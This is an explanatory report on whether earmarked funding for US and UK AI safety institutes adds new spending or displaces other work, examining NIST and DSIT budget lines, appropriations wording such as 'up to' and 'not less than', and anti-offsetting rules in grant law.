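# Does earmarked public money for AI safety add to spending or displace it?

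## When an earmark adds money and when it only changes the label

Some governments now earmark money for AI safety, which here means research, testing and technical standards that reduce the risk of serious harm from artificial intelligence. In the United States, this money funds the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. In the United Kingdom, earmarked money funds the AI Security Institute, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The full amount is new spending on safety only if nobody else, inside or outside government, spends less on safety as a result, but advocates who campaigned for the money tend to count all of it as new.

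In March 2024, the US Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on setting up the American AI safety institute. *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024) shows that NIST "reprogrammed" the money from the funds of its existing laboratories, which Congress had just cut from $890 million to $857 million. A bipartisan group of lawmakers had asked for $10 million on top of NIST's existing appropriations. They did not get it, according to FedScoop's *NSF, NIST appropriations cuts met with disappointment as Biden seeks increases*, and a Democratic staffer of the House science committee said that other areas of the agency's research could be cut instead.

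### Where the ten million can come from

The nearest source of money for an earmark is safety work already under way in the same agency. NIST was already doing such work in 2024, since Szakal writes that the agency will "continue" to lead federal work on the measurement and evaluation of safe and trustworthy AI. If an agency only moves an existing team and its funding into a new institute, the institute can have a $10 million budget without any increase in the country's spending on AI safety.

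The next source is the agency's other work, which the House staffer had in mind, though it is often hard to tell which work loses money. Szakal lists sixteen activities, from quantum information science to robotics training, that NIST would hold at the previous year's level, so the reduction had to fall on laboratory work outside that list.

Other agencies may also lose money if they share a top line with the institute's parent. A top line is the total that a committee, department or agency may spend across its separate budget lines. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.06 billion for a bill that covers NIST's parent department, the Department of Justice, the space agency NASA and the National Science Foundation. The committee describes its task as balancing competing priorities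 "while having limited resources". An extra $10 million for NIST within that total would leave $10 million less for the rest. That is about one dollar in 8,100, too little for anyone at NASA to identify as a loss.

Money from outside the national budget can stop as well. A foundation that pays for safety research at a university may conclude that the government has taken over and turn to another cause. Lower levels of government can react the same way. The Congressional Budget Office's *Discretionary Spending* warns that federal grants may not raise net spending on an activity, because states and localities may cut their own funding in response.

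Finally, the legislature can raise the total and pay for it with new taxes or borrowing. No other public programme then has to shrink in the same year, though the cost falls on taxpayers or later budgets. This was hardly an option in 2024, when Congress held overall discretionary spending (the part of the federal budget that it sets each year in appropriation acts) at about the previous year's level. *Many Science Agencies Cut in Final FY24 Budget* (Ambrose, 2024) describes a "mostly zero-sum budget" in which science agencies often lost out.

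The $10 million in public money must come from some combination of cuts to the agency's own safety work, cuts to its other work, cuts to other agencies, and new taxes or borrowing. The foundation's response to the institute doesn't have to add up to any set amount. The foundation may leave its giving unchanged, cut it by a lot, or even increase it because its grantees can now work with a public institute.

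### The terms

An appropriation is a legislature's grant of authority to spend a stated sum. *A Glossary of Terms Used in the Federal Budget Process* (2005), from GAO, the audit office of Congress, explains that an appropriation gives an agency the right to commit that sum within a stated period but does not set aside cash in the Treasury. An authorisation permits a programme and usually provides no money. Congress authorised $1.65 billion for NIST for fiscal year 2024 but appropriated $1.46 billion, according to Axios' *Congress stuffs NIST's budget with hundreds of millions in earmarks* (2024). A bill that the House science committee approved in June 2026 would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI, though its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the true need is closer to $100 million. An advocate who counts that $20 million as public money won is counting money that the bill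 would not itself provide. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

An earmark is money set aside for a named purpose inside a larger budget. Budget lawyers also use the word for revenue that a law reserves for one purpose, such as lottery income for schools, and American journalists use it for local projects that members of Congress request for their districts. These member-requested projects came to $303 million in NIST's 2024 budget, by Axios' count. They have nothing to do with AI safety, but they can mislead anyone who reads only account totals. Because of them, NIST's main research account rose from $953 million to $1,080 million in the same year that its laboratories lost $33 million.

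The baseline for measuring displacement is what each line would have received without the earmark. For programmes that depend on yearly appropriations, GAO defines the official budget baseline as the most recent appropriation adjusted for inflation, which is sensible for projecting a deficit but poor for measuring displacement. At NIST, for example, if the institute used its full $10 million and spent all of it on new work, other laboratory work fell from $890.5 million in 2023 to $847.2 million in 2024. A reader who used 2023 as the baseline would blame the institute for the whole $43.3 million drop. But if Congress would have appropriated $857.2 million for the laboratories anyway, the institute displaced $10 million and had nothing to do with the other $33.3 million. A reader who used 2022 as the baseline would see no loss, since a Senate Republican aide told FedScoop that the reduced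 level was still above that year's.

Aid donors face this difficulty too. *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid* (Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu, 1998) describes how donors use a government's past budgets to work out what it would have spent on schools, for example, and then require it to spend the aid in addition to that amount. The method fails when several donors pay for the same thing without coordinating, when some of the money bypasses the budget, or when the government's own resources change from year to year by more than the aid is worth. At NIST, that change was more than three times the earmark.

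The official baseline can also hide displacement from the second year on. Once an institute has received $10 million, the baseline includes that amount, so an unchanged budget line shows as zero change, even though the work the money would otherwise have paid for is still unfunded.

Fungibility is a budget holder's ability to offset an earmark by moving its own unrestricted money elsewhere. Crowding out is a fall in other spending caused by the new public money, and crowding in is a rise. The displacement rate, d, is the fall in other spending caused by one extra earmarked dollar, and the additional share is one minus d. If d is 0.3, each extra earmarked dollar reduces other spending by thirty cents, leaving seventy cents of additional spending. The rate is negative when crowding in outweighs crowding out. It can exceed one, for instance when a foundation closes a whole programme because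 a small public one has opened.

### One earmark, three rates

A displacement rate has no meaning unless we specify which account the "other spending" in that definition comes from. Most disagreement about whether an earmark "really" added money comes from people looking at different accounts.

In an invented example, a legislature sets aside $10 million for a safety institute and raises $1 million of it by borrowing. The other $9 million comes from cuts. The host agency cuts $3 million from its own safety testing and $4 million from its other laboratories. A second research agency under the same top-line budget loses a $1 million materials science project, and a grant programme for courts loses $1 million. Separately, a foundation ends $1 million of safety grants to universities and gives the money to a health charity.

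| Fall in spending ($ million) | AI safety, public and private | All public research | All public spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host agency's own safety testing | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Host agency's other laboratories | – | 4 | 4 |
| Second research agency | – | 1 | 1 |
| Grants for courts | – | – | 1 |
| Foundation's safety grants | 1 | – | – |
| Total fall | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Displacement rate | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
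| Additional spending | 6 | 2 | 1 |

All these rates are correct. A safety advocate can truthfully claim $6 million of additional work in the field, while a science minister sees research as a whole grow by $2 million and a finance minister sees the budget grow by $1 million. The accounts are not nested, because the foundation's million counts in the safety account but in neither of the public ones. A researcher who knows the rate for all public spending therefore cannot infer the rate for safety, or even an upper limit on it.

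In a study for the Mercatus Center, the economists George R. Crowley and Adam J. Hoffer found that when American states reserved tax revenue for a named category, this did little to raise spending on that category but raised spending outside it. An earmark can therefore increase total government spending even when it adds little to the category it names.

These figures measure only dollars, not whether the materials project or the court grants were worth as much as the institute's work. That comparison matters for any judgement of the advocacy, but it requires a separate calculation.

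### Binding and non-binding earmarks

How much of an earmark a budget holder can offset depends mainly on what it would have spent on safety anyway. Suppose an agency has funds B that it may spend as it likes, and would choose to spend s of them on safety. The legislature now orders it to spend at least e of B on safety and gives it no extra money.

Suppose a carve-out requires an agency to spend at least e on AI safety, and the agency would have spent s without it. If e is no larger than s, the agency relabels part of its safety budget as the earmark, and safety spending doesn't change. If e is larger than s, the agency has to raise safety spending to e, so the earmark adds e − s. Economists call this kind of earmark binding. Safety spending under a carve-out is therefore the larger of s and e.

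Suppose an agency has a fixed budget B of $100 million, and an earmark e requires it to spend at least $10 million of that on safety. If it would have spent $12 million on safety anyway, the earmark adds nothing, and the displacement rate within its safety spending is 1. If it would have spent $8 million, the earmark adds $2 million, the rate is 0.8, and spending on the agency's other work falls from $92 million to $90 million. If it would have spent nothing, the earmark adds the full $10 million, the rate is zero, and spending on other work falls by $10 million.

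In the middle case, the rate of 0.8 is an average. The first $8 million of the earmark added nothing, so only the last $2 million added to safety spending. If the legislature later raises the line from $10 million to $20 million and the agency's own wishes stay the same, the whole increase adds to safety spending. A rate measured on an institute's first appropriation is therefore a poor guide to the rate on an increase, and the error can help or hurt the advocates' case.

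If the legislature instead supplies the $10 million as new money, the agency has $110 million in all, and part of the earmark acts like income. If the agency spends a fixed share of its free funds on safety, the one that chose $12 million out of $100 million would choose $13.2 million out of $110 million. The earmark still does not bind, since $13.2 million exceeds $10 million, but safety gains $1.2 million because the agency spends part of the new money on each of its priorities. The agency that chose $8 million would now choose $8.8 million. That is below the required $10 million, so the earmark binds and safety spending is $10 million.

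| Safety spending by choice | Before the earmark: safety / other work | $10 million carved out: safety / other work | $10 million of new money: safety / other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 / 88 | 12 / 88 | 13.2 / 96.8 |
| 8 | 8 / 92 | 10 / 90 | 10 / 100 |
| 0 | 0 / 100 | 10 / 90 | 10 / 100 |

*All figures in $ million; the agency starts with free funds of $100 million.*

In the second row, safety gets $10 million whether the money is new or carved out of the existing budget. The $10 million difference goes entirely to the agency's other work, which gains $8 million over its starting point instead of losing $2 million. On this reasoning, the lawmakers who wanted NIST's $10 million on top of existing appropriations were mainly protecting the other laboratories. New money for one agency still has to come from the overall budget or from taxpayers, so the loss moves outside the agency but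 doesn't disappear.

The model supposes a budget holder that offsets whatever it can. *A Panel Data Analysis* relaxes this. Feyzioglu and colleagues let a government treat only a portion of earmarked aid, written φ (phi), as if it were ordinary revenue; the rest it spends on the named purpose in addition to what it would have spent anyway. If m is the share of an extra free dollar that would go to that purpose, each earmarked dollar of new money adds 1 − φ from the part the government leaves alone and φm from the part it treats as income. The displacement rate within the purpose is thus

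d = φ(1 − m).

When φ is 0, the earmark displaces no spending. When φ is 1, the displacement rate d is 1 − m, as in the first row of the table, where m is 0.12 and d is 0.88. When φ is 0.5 and m is 0.08, d is 0.46, and the agency that used to spend $8 million on safety ends up spending $13.4 million. The formula holds only while the budget holder still spends some of its own money on the purpose. Once it has none left to withdraw, the earmark binds and φ no longer matters.

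It is harder to say what determines φ. If an agency cuts its own safety work when an earmark arrives, the committee may notice and reduce next year's budget. Feyzioglu and colleagues mention the penalty of "being 'caught' redirecting funds" but do not model it. They take φ as given and estimate it from data, separately for each sector. Theory therefore sets the limits of φ, but only evidence can establish its value. *Earmarked Grants and Accountability in Government* argues that grants of a fixed size do not usually affect spending choices directly. The flypaper effect is a contrary finding that grant money tends to stay where it is first put more than simple theory predicts.

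In the model, the earmark is a floor, but Congress gave NIST "up to" $10 million, which on its face is a ceiling and cannot force an agency to spend more on anything. Such a line can still add to safety spending if the agency wanted to spend the money and needed permission to move it, or if its leaders read the line as an instruction they had better follow. In those cases, whether the earmark is binding depends more on politics than on the text.

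### Programmes that start from nothing

Advocates of a new institute can often rightly say that it displaces no money for its purpose because none existed. An agency offsets an earmark by withdrawing its own money from the same field, which it cannot do if it spends nothing there. The last row of the table shows this case, with a displacement rate of zero for safety.

When an agency's total budget is fixed, any money an earmark adds to safety work comes out of its other work. The agency in the same row has no existing safety work to count toward the $10 million, so a carve-out takes the full amount from other work. The agency that already spent $8 million on safety lost only $2 million of other work.

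Spending of zero last year also does not prove that s, the amount NIST would have spent without the earmark, is zero. The White House had already called for the institute in an executive order on AI, so NIST might well have found some money for it without a line from Congress. UNU-WIDER, the United Nations University's institute for development economics, makes the same point about aid in a brief on work by Leiderer. A government can offset project aid, even though the money seems tied to its purpose, if it goes to a sector where the government would otherwise have to spend. By that reasoning, an institute that was coming anyway is a poor example of an earmark that funds something new. If NIST would have spent $6 million on it without the earmark, a binding line of $10 million added $4 million.

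The estimated displacement rate also depends heavily on how broadly the purpose is defined. Before 2024, NIST spent nothing on a body called the AI Safety Institute, but it did spend money on testing AI systems and writing standards for them, and the new institute may have absorbed part of that spending. A narrow definition always produces a low displacement rate, and an advocate who chooses the definition after seeing the budget can get almost any rate they want.

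A binding earmark can also stop binding over time. Suppose an agency had no interest in AI safety when its $10 million earmark began, but three years later, with more capable systems in use and more alarm about them, it would choose to spend $15 million even without the earmark. The $10 million line is still in the budget, but it no longer adds to spending. Doubling it to $20 million would add $5 million.

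## Which budget pays for a new line under American and British rules

The United States and Britain both fix large budget totals before small lines, so where an extra dollar for an AI safety institute comes from depends largely on when an advocate wins it. The dollar has to come from other spending under the narrowest budget total already fixed. If only the national total is fixed, any public programme could lose money, but once the agency's own total is fixed, only the agency's other work can.

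### From the national total to the subcommittee

Congress is supposed to begin with a total for all discretionary spending, which the House and Senate appropriations committees each divide among twelve subcommittees. A member can formally object to a bill that exceeds its subcommittee's allocation, known as a 302(b) allocation after a section of the Congressional Budget Act of 1974. Before Congress fixes the total, money for NIST can come from taxpayers or borrowing. After that, a larger allocation for the subcommittee that funds NIST leaves less for the others, such as those for defence or health.

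In practice, Congress often doesn't follow this order. In October 2026 it still had no agreed total for fiscal year 2027, which limited what subcommittees could settle in their own bills, according to *The Topline*, the law firm Steptoe's newsletter on appropriations. Its November 2026 issue put the gap between the parties at hundreds of billions of dollars. The House and Senate committees drafted bills anyway, each to its own allocation. For the bill that covers NIST, the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* provides $77.341 billion, compared with $81.06 billion in the Senate. The $3.7 billion difference is more than 370 times what CAISI receives in a year, so the choice of allocation will affect other agencies' budgets far more than CAISI could.

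NIST competes for money with the Department of Justice, NASA and the National Science Foundation because Congress funds all of them through one subcommittee. The 2026 appropriations act provided $37.1 billion for Justice, $33.2 billion for the science agencies (nearly all of it for NASA and the National Science Foundation), $11.1 billion for the Department of Commerce, which includes NIST, and $1.2 billion for smaller bodies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026).

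Commerce spending appears to have displaced spending on the science agencies from 2025 to 2026, but CAISI had no part in this because its own line did not grow. The total rose by only $185 million, while Commerce gained $744 million and the science agencies lost $712 million. Most of the Commerce gain went to NIST, whose main research account grew by $392 million and whose construction account grew by almost $300 million. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* counts more than $1.7 billion of member-requested projects in the 2026 act, and the 2025 act had none. Because the total rose so little, everything else in the bill must together have lost about $1.5 billion. These local projects therefore seem to be the main competition for other science spending in this subcommittee.

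A president's budget request is a poor guide to which agencies will lose money. For 2026 the administration asked Congress to cut the science agencies by 33.0%, but Congress cut them by 2.1%. For 2027 the administration has asked for a 31.3% cut to the science agencies and a 13.0% increase for the Justice Department. An advocate who used such a request as the baseline could present almost any surviving science budget line as a gain.

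A subcommittee can also spend somewhat more than its allocation by cancelling old, unspent balances or limiting withdrawals from the Crime Victims Fund, which pays for services to victims of crime, and counting the savings against new spending. The Congressional Research Service leaves these adjustments out of its totals, which helps explain why it puts the 2026 act at $82.6 billion when the committees put it at about $78 billion. A new line displaces no other spending if it draws on a cancelled balance that nobody would have spent.

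### Inside the NIST account

Congress appropriates money to accounts, and an agency can move money within an account much more easily than between accounts. Stiff (2021) explains in *Regular Appropriations Acts*, written for the Congressional Research Service, that an agency needs statutory authority to transfer money from one account to another. Moving money within an account, called reprogramming, needs no such authority, though the committees attach conditions to it.

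NIST has separate accounts for research, industrial programmes and construction. *H.R. 8845* (2026), the House Appropriations Committee's bill for 2027, would put $1 billion into the research account, down from $1.249 billion in 2026. It reserves $274.6 million of that for member-requested projects and forbids NIST to use that money for anything else. This leaves about $725 million for the rest of the account's work, slightly less than the administration requested for the whole account. The bill also sets the amount for NIST's manufacturing programmes, but its NIST paragraphs do not mention AI.

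If this bill became law and NIST then expanded CAISI, NIST could not take the money from the local projects, and could take it from the manufacturing programmes only with separate authority. Otherwise, the money would have to come out of the $725 million for NIST's laboratories and its other AI work, leaving less for both.

### "Not less than", "up to" and "encourages"

An earmark can set a spending floor, set a ceiling or only suggest a use for the money. An older report by the Congressional Research Service describes "not less than" as a floor, whereas "up to" permits any smaller amount, including zero. The committees' 2026 reports on the National Science Foundation include all three kinds. The Council of Graduate Schools' *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025) lists "not less than" $255 million for a programme that helps states with little federal research money, and "up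 to" $200 million for regional innovation centres. The Senate committee also wanted 17% of the foundation's research funding to reach those states "to the maximum extent practicable", which would let the foundation miss the target if it had a good explanation. The Council of Graduate Schools' *House Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025) reports that the House committee only "encourages" the foundation to continue its efforts to train an AI workforce. Such wording comes with no money, so an agency that follows it has to use funds it already holds.

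Some directions require work but provide no money for it. Mondaq's *Congress Enacts AI Provisions In Five-Bill Spending Package* (2026) lists several from that year, including one for a Treasury report on AI in sanctions and anti-money-laundering programmes, due within 270 days. The staff who write such a report put other tasks aside, and no budget line shows which ones.

The explanatory statement for 2026, in which the committees set out how agencies should use the money, provides "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement work and "up to" $10 million to expand that work through CAISI, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ. The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of the House sought more for 2027, describes the $10 million as "allocated" to the centre, which makes it sound like a firm commitment when it is a maximum.

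The letter also counts the $10 million as part of the $55 million. On that reading, NIST could meet the floor by spending $55 million on AI work elsewhere and nothing on CAISI, or $45 million elsewhere and $10 million on CAISI. Total AI spending would be the same either way. If NIST would have spent exactly $55 million on AI anyway, the CAISI line only determines which part of NIST does the work. Whether safety work gains then depends on what the $10 million would otherwise have funded.

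### How far the wording binds

These phrases carry less legal weight because they appear in the explanatory statement, not in the act that Congress passes and the president signs. Stiff therefore concludes that language in such documents does not bind an agency on its own, even when it sounds mandatory. In one of his examples, Congress appropriated $500,000 for the FBI to review how it had carried out the 9/11 Commission's recommendations. The explanatory statement also required the FBI to report its findings to the committees. Campaigners sued because they considered the report inadequate, but the court found that the act funded the review and did not require a report.

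An act can give such a document legal force by referring to it clearly enough. H.R. 8845 does this for the member-requested projects at NIST by requiring their funding to match the amounts in a table in the committee's report. Stiff found no case on whether this method works for spending directions in an appropriations act, but decisions in related areas suggest that it does.

A general clause in the 2026 act, as printed in the Congressional Record (2026), gives the explanatory statement the same effect as a "joint explanatory statement of a committee of conference", the document that negotiators from the two chambers write when they settle a bill. The clause seems to add little, because in *Roeder v. Islamic Republic of Iran*, which Stiff also describes, a federal appeals court held that a statement of that kind lacked the force of law. A local project in NIST's budget therefore probably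 has better legal protection than the national AI institute.

Even so, Stiff notes that agencies do not usually disregard the committees' views. The legal weakness matters for estimating displacement mostly when an agency's leaders or the White House want to spend the money on something else.

### Moving money after the act has passed

The limits on reprogramming determine how much an agency can offset an earmark without notifying Congress. Under section 505 of H.R. 8845, an agency must notify both appropriations committees 30 days before it reprogrammes funds to start or end a programme, or to reorganise or rename an office. It must give the same notice before increasing a programme by more than $500,000 or 5%, whichever is less, or cutting one by 5%. The two limits on increases are equal for a programme of $10 million.

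Suppose NIST wanted to add $10 million to CAISI by cutting all its other work in the $725 million by the same proportion. Each programme would lose about 1.4%, well below the 5% at which a cut requires notice. The committees would hear about the increase but would get no separate notice of the cuts. Within a large programme, NIST could close a small team without reaching the 5% threshold. The notices therefore tend to omit many of the cuts that fund an increase.

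The 2026 statement was stricter. According to Federal Budget IQ, it barred agencies from cutting or reprogramming any programme it listed without the committees' prior approval, and required spending plans within 45 days of the act. A spending plan is a better source for an estimate than the act, because it shows how the agency divided the money that Congress had not allocated to specific programmes.

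### When Congress repeats last year's budget

If Congress misses the start of the fiscal year on October 1, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which keeps most programmes at the previous year's rate. Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* (2026) explains that such a resolution generally restricts new programmes unless Congress grants an exception, which budget staff call an "anomaly". While the resolution is in force, an increase that a committee has approved in a draft bill neither adds to spending nor displaces it. Existing lines continue, along with any displacement they caused.

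Mondaq's *Washington’s New Deadline* reports that fiscal year 2027 began under a continuing resolution, passed by large majorities in both chambers, that runs to December 11, 2026. By late November the House had passed three of the twelve regular bills and the Senate none, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). The White House budget office then asked for a list of exceptions to a further resolution that would last until March 31. The list includes $2 billion for NASA's Artemis moon programme, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). An AI institute that needs to grow before Congress passes a full budget has to get onto the same list.

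A full-year continuing resolution can also produce a misleading cut. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025) shows that NIST's research account fell by $223 million, or 20.6%, in 2025. The drop equaled the previous year's funding for member-requested projects, which Congress left out. Funding for NIST's laboratories stayed at about $857 million, so CAISI's continuing line cannot explain the fall. That line could only have taken money from other work within the $857 million, which was losing value to inflation.

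### Money outside the usual total

Congress can also fund an agency through a supplemental appropriation, a separate act for needs that the regular budget did not cover. If Congress designates the money as emergency spending, it generally falls outside the usual limits on discretionary spending. In fiscal year 2025, the agencies funded through NIST's appropriations subcommittee had $82.5 billion in regular appropriations, $3.5 billion in supplemental money and $1.4 billion that earlier laws had provided in advance.

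Money of this kind does not require any other agency in the subcommittee to give anything up in the same year, but it may not arrive. Congress designated $2 billion for these agencies in 2025 as an emergency requirement, on condition that the president agree. The budget office designated only $1.441 billion, so the other $559 million lacked the required approval.

Congress can also fund a new line through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass certain tax and spending changes by a simple majority, without the 60 votes that most bills need. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reports that the administration asked for $350 billion in defence money through reconciliation for 2027, including $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the defence request into their regular bill, where it counts toward the committee's total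 and competes with other spending.

If Congress gave CAISI a large sum through reconciliation, the institute would at first displace little other spending inside NIST. Once the money ran out, CAISI would need regular appropriations to pay its staff, and displacement would begin. House appropriators made a similar objection to the defence plan, arguing that recurring purchases belong in the annual bills. Congress might also cut an agency's regular appropriation as soon as it expects outside money, in which case displacement would start immediately.

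### The British route

In British spending reviews, the Treasury sets each department's limits for several years at a time, with separate limits for day-to-day and capital spending. Research and development mostly counts as capital, and a department cannot normally use capital money for day-to-day costs without the Treasury's agreement. Parliament approves each department's spending every year, but in totals too broad to set one institute's budget.

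During the spending review, extra money for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) comes from other departments, taxes or borrowing. Afterwards, DSIT has to fit a new safety line within its own spending limit unless the Treasury supplies more. Another department can transfer money to DSIT for a joint programme, but that department then has less. An American institute competes for money with the police and the space programme in the same appropriations bill, while the British institute competes most directly with other research programmes.

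DSIT has a research budget of £58.5 billion for the four years from 2026/27, and its published plan (DSIT, 2025) breaks down £55.4 billion of it. About 70% of that goes to UK Research and Innovation, the body that funds most public research in British universities. The AI Security Institute gets £60 million a year. Some large lines are hard to cut. The UK's contribution to EU research programmes follows an international agreement, and the Met Office must make a contractual payment for a supercomputer in 2027/28. A 3% rise in the EU contribution would cost more than the AI Security Institute does. The remaining £3.1 billion is for programmes whose details DSIT was still finalising. If a new line draws on that money, no published figure will fall.

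DSIT also reserves the right to reallocate money mid-plan when a programme underspends, for example because few researchers apply, and to "deprioritise" investments that do not deliver the expected outcomes in favour of better ones. It calls the published figures a guide and does not expect final spending to match them exactly. A new AI safety line is therefore most likely to take money from programmes that are slow to spend or have weak results. Losing money it could not have used this year does a programme little harm, unless it had planned to use the money later.

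The same flexibility can take money away from safety. Suppose the AI Security Institute spends £55 million of its £60 million. DSIT could give the other £5 million to another programme, perhaps the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, whose budget DSIT wants to raise if good opportunities appear. It could also use the Treasury's Budget Exchange scheme, which lets departments give up an expected underspend in one year and receive a matching increase in the next, within limits. The institute's work is only delayed if it gets the £5 million back, but if another programme gets the money, £5 million earmarked for safety has gone to something else.

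A ring-fence would prevent this. It reserves a sum for one purpose, and the department needs permission, usually from the Treasury, to spend anything left over on something else. A line in a published plan is not a ring-fence by itself. Even a ring-fence only controls the money inside it, so DSIT could still cut AI safety grants that it funds through another programme.

### Clauses that try to prevent offsetting

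Legislators have long known that recipients offset earmarked grants by cutting their own spending, and American grant law has several remedies. One is a maintenance-of-effort rule, which requires a recipient to keep up its own spending. Under Title I, the main federal grant for schools with many poor pupils, a school district generally keeps its full grant if state and local spending is at least 90% of the previous year's. A district that spends $10 million of non-federal money and receives a $1 million grant could therefore cut its own spending to $9 million, offsetting the entire grant, and still comply. The next year it could cut to $8.1 million, because the rule compares each year with the one before.

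Even a stricter rule, with a floor of 100%, does not stop an agency from cancelling increases it would otherwise have made. If an agency would have raised its own AI safety budget from $10 million to $15 million but holds it at $10 million after an earmark arrives, it meets the rule in full even though the earmark has displaced $5 million. This gap is serious in AI safety because most agencies started from almost nothing.

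A "supplement, not supplant" rule addresses displacement more directly, since it forbids a recipient to use a grant to replace money it would otherwise have spent itself. But it is hard to prove what the recipient would have spent. Before 2015, Title I auditors presumed a violation if, for example, a district used the grant for something it had paid for with its own money the year before. A district could avoid the presumption by charging new activities to the grant and letting its older programmes shrink. Congress then changed the test, and districts now have to show that they distribute state and local money among schools without giving Title I schools less because of the grant. This makes it harder to shift money between schools, but a district can still pass the test while cutting its contribution to all of them.

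Compliance was poor at first. Federal auditors in the 1960s found districts using Title I money as general aid, and Congress tightened the rules in 1970. The audits are good evidence that naming a purpose in law does not ensure that money is spent on it. They cannot be used to estimate a displacement rate, because auditors checked whether particular costs were allowed, not what districts would have spent without the grant. For the same reason, a district could pass an audit even if its total spending on poor pupils rose by much less than the grant.

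Matching requirements make the recipient contribute. H.R. 8845 requires states that receive federal money for Pacific salmon conservation to contribute at least 33% of that amount themselves, in cash or documented in-kind contributions. A state that receives $3 million must therefore contribute about $1 million, but if it already spends that much on salmon, it may be able to count that spending and add nothing new. In-kind contributions make this easier, because staff time the state already pays for can count towards the match. A university that matches an AI safety grant with the salaries of its existing professors would be doing much the same.

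Auditors can use a separate account to confirm that a recipient spent the grant on its stated purpose, but the account does not restrict spending from other funds. A separate account for CAISI, for example, would not stop NIST from cutting AI testing in its laboratories.

The NIST paragraphs of H.R. 8845 contain no clause of these kinds for AI. The closest thing in the 2026 budget is the $55 million floor for NIST's AI work, which limits how much NIST can cut that work to pay for CAISI. The floor would protect NIST's other AI work better if it excluded CAISI and Congress funded CAISI on top of it. Even then, NIST could take CAISI's money from laboratories that do not work on AI.

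### Who is most likely to lose

The likely loser in the table is inferred from the budget rules, assuming that the institute spends the money and that the agency would not have spent it on the same work anyway.

| Type of money | Most likely loser |
|---|---|
| US: instruction or encouragement with no sum attached | Other tasks of the same staff |
| US: "up to" line in an unchanged NIST account | NIST's other AI work, then its other laboratories |
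| US: "not less than" line in an unchanged NIST account | NIST laboratory work that no floor or legal restriction protects |
| US: larger NIST account within a fixed subcommittee allocation | Other Commerce agencies, Justice, NASA or the National Science Foundation |
| US: larger subcommittee allocation within a fixed national total | Programmes under other subcommittees |
| US: existing line under a continuing resolution | The same work that lost money the year before |
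| US: emergency or reconciliation money | Taxpayers and later budgets, then other regular programmes once the money runs out |
| UK: higher DSIT limit in a spending review | Other departments, or taxpayers and later budgets |
| UK: new line within DSIT's existing limit | DSIT research programmes that underspend or have weak results |
| UK: another programme's underspend, moved to safety | That programme's later work, if it still needed the money |

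## Budget lines of the American and British AI institutes

The budget rules suggest which programs are likely to lose money to an earmark. Published figures show whether those programs got less, but seldom why. CAISI's funding stayed at $10 million a year from 2024 to 2026, while the larger budget that contains it changed by hundreds of millions of dollars.

### NIST's large increase in 2026

In an update from June 2026, Szakal separates NIST's own work from member-requested projects.

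| $ million | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request | 2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories, including CAISI | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Member-requested research projects | 0 | 405.3 | 0 | 274.6 |
| Manufacturing programmes | 212.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
| NIST's own buildings | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Member-requested construction | 0 | 257.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |

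NIST's total budget rose by $690.1 million in 2026, or about 60%. Projects requested by members of Congress account for $663.2 million of the rise. Funding for NIST's own buildings grew by $40.2 million, and funding for its laboratories, which include CAISI, fell by $13.3 million.

Advocates' summaries can leave out these details. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which had led a coalition letter asking for more money for NIST, reported that the 2026 bill "increases funding for NIST to $1.85 billion", from $1.16 billion the year before. Both totals are right, but most of the increase is for local projects rather than AI standards. ARI also says the bill provides "up to" $55 million for NIST's AI work, but the text that Federal Budget IQ quotes makes that sum a minimum.

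A second letter, signed by 26 organisations in April 2026 and published by ARI (2026), urged the House appropriators to maintain "these funding levels" and raise them. It listed $1.85 billion for NIST, $55 million for AI and $10 million for CAISI. Congress could meet the NIST figure with local projects alone while the laboratories continued to shrink, so the signatories could learn much about AI safety funding only from the AI and CAISI figures.

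The figures give little support to the idea that the local projects took the laboratories' money. If each project dollar had come out of the laboratories' budget, that budget should have risen sharply in 2025, when the projects disappeared, and fallen sharply in 2026, when they returned at $405.3 million. Instead, the laboratories gained nothing in 2025 and lost only 1.6% in 2026.

That comparison is limited because Congress funded 2025 through a full-year continuing resolution, which gave appropriators little chance to move money into the laboratories. The projects may also have displaced spending elsewhere in the subcommittee's bill. But the laboratory line on its own is weak evidence that the projects displaced NIST's research, and even weaker evidence that CAISI did, since CAISI's line did not grow that year.

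Besides research, the $10 million might otherwise have gone to NIST's buildings, for work such as repairing roofs and ventilation. The extra money for buildings was three times the laboratories' loss. A 2023 National Academies report put the cost of repairing and modernising NIST's sites at about $500 million a year for at least 12 years, according to McKenzie (2026), in *House Republicans Propose Cutting Science Budgets, but by Less than Trump*.

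### Ten million or eleven

The committees allowed CAISI up to $10 million in 2026, but Szakal calculates the 2027 increase from a base of $11.0 million. The figures for all of NIST's AI work also differ by $1 million. The floor was $55 million, but *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a hearing on the 2027 request, gives the agency's 2026 figure as $56.0 million.

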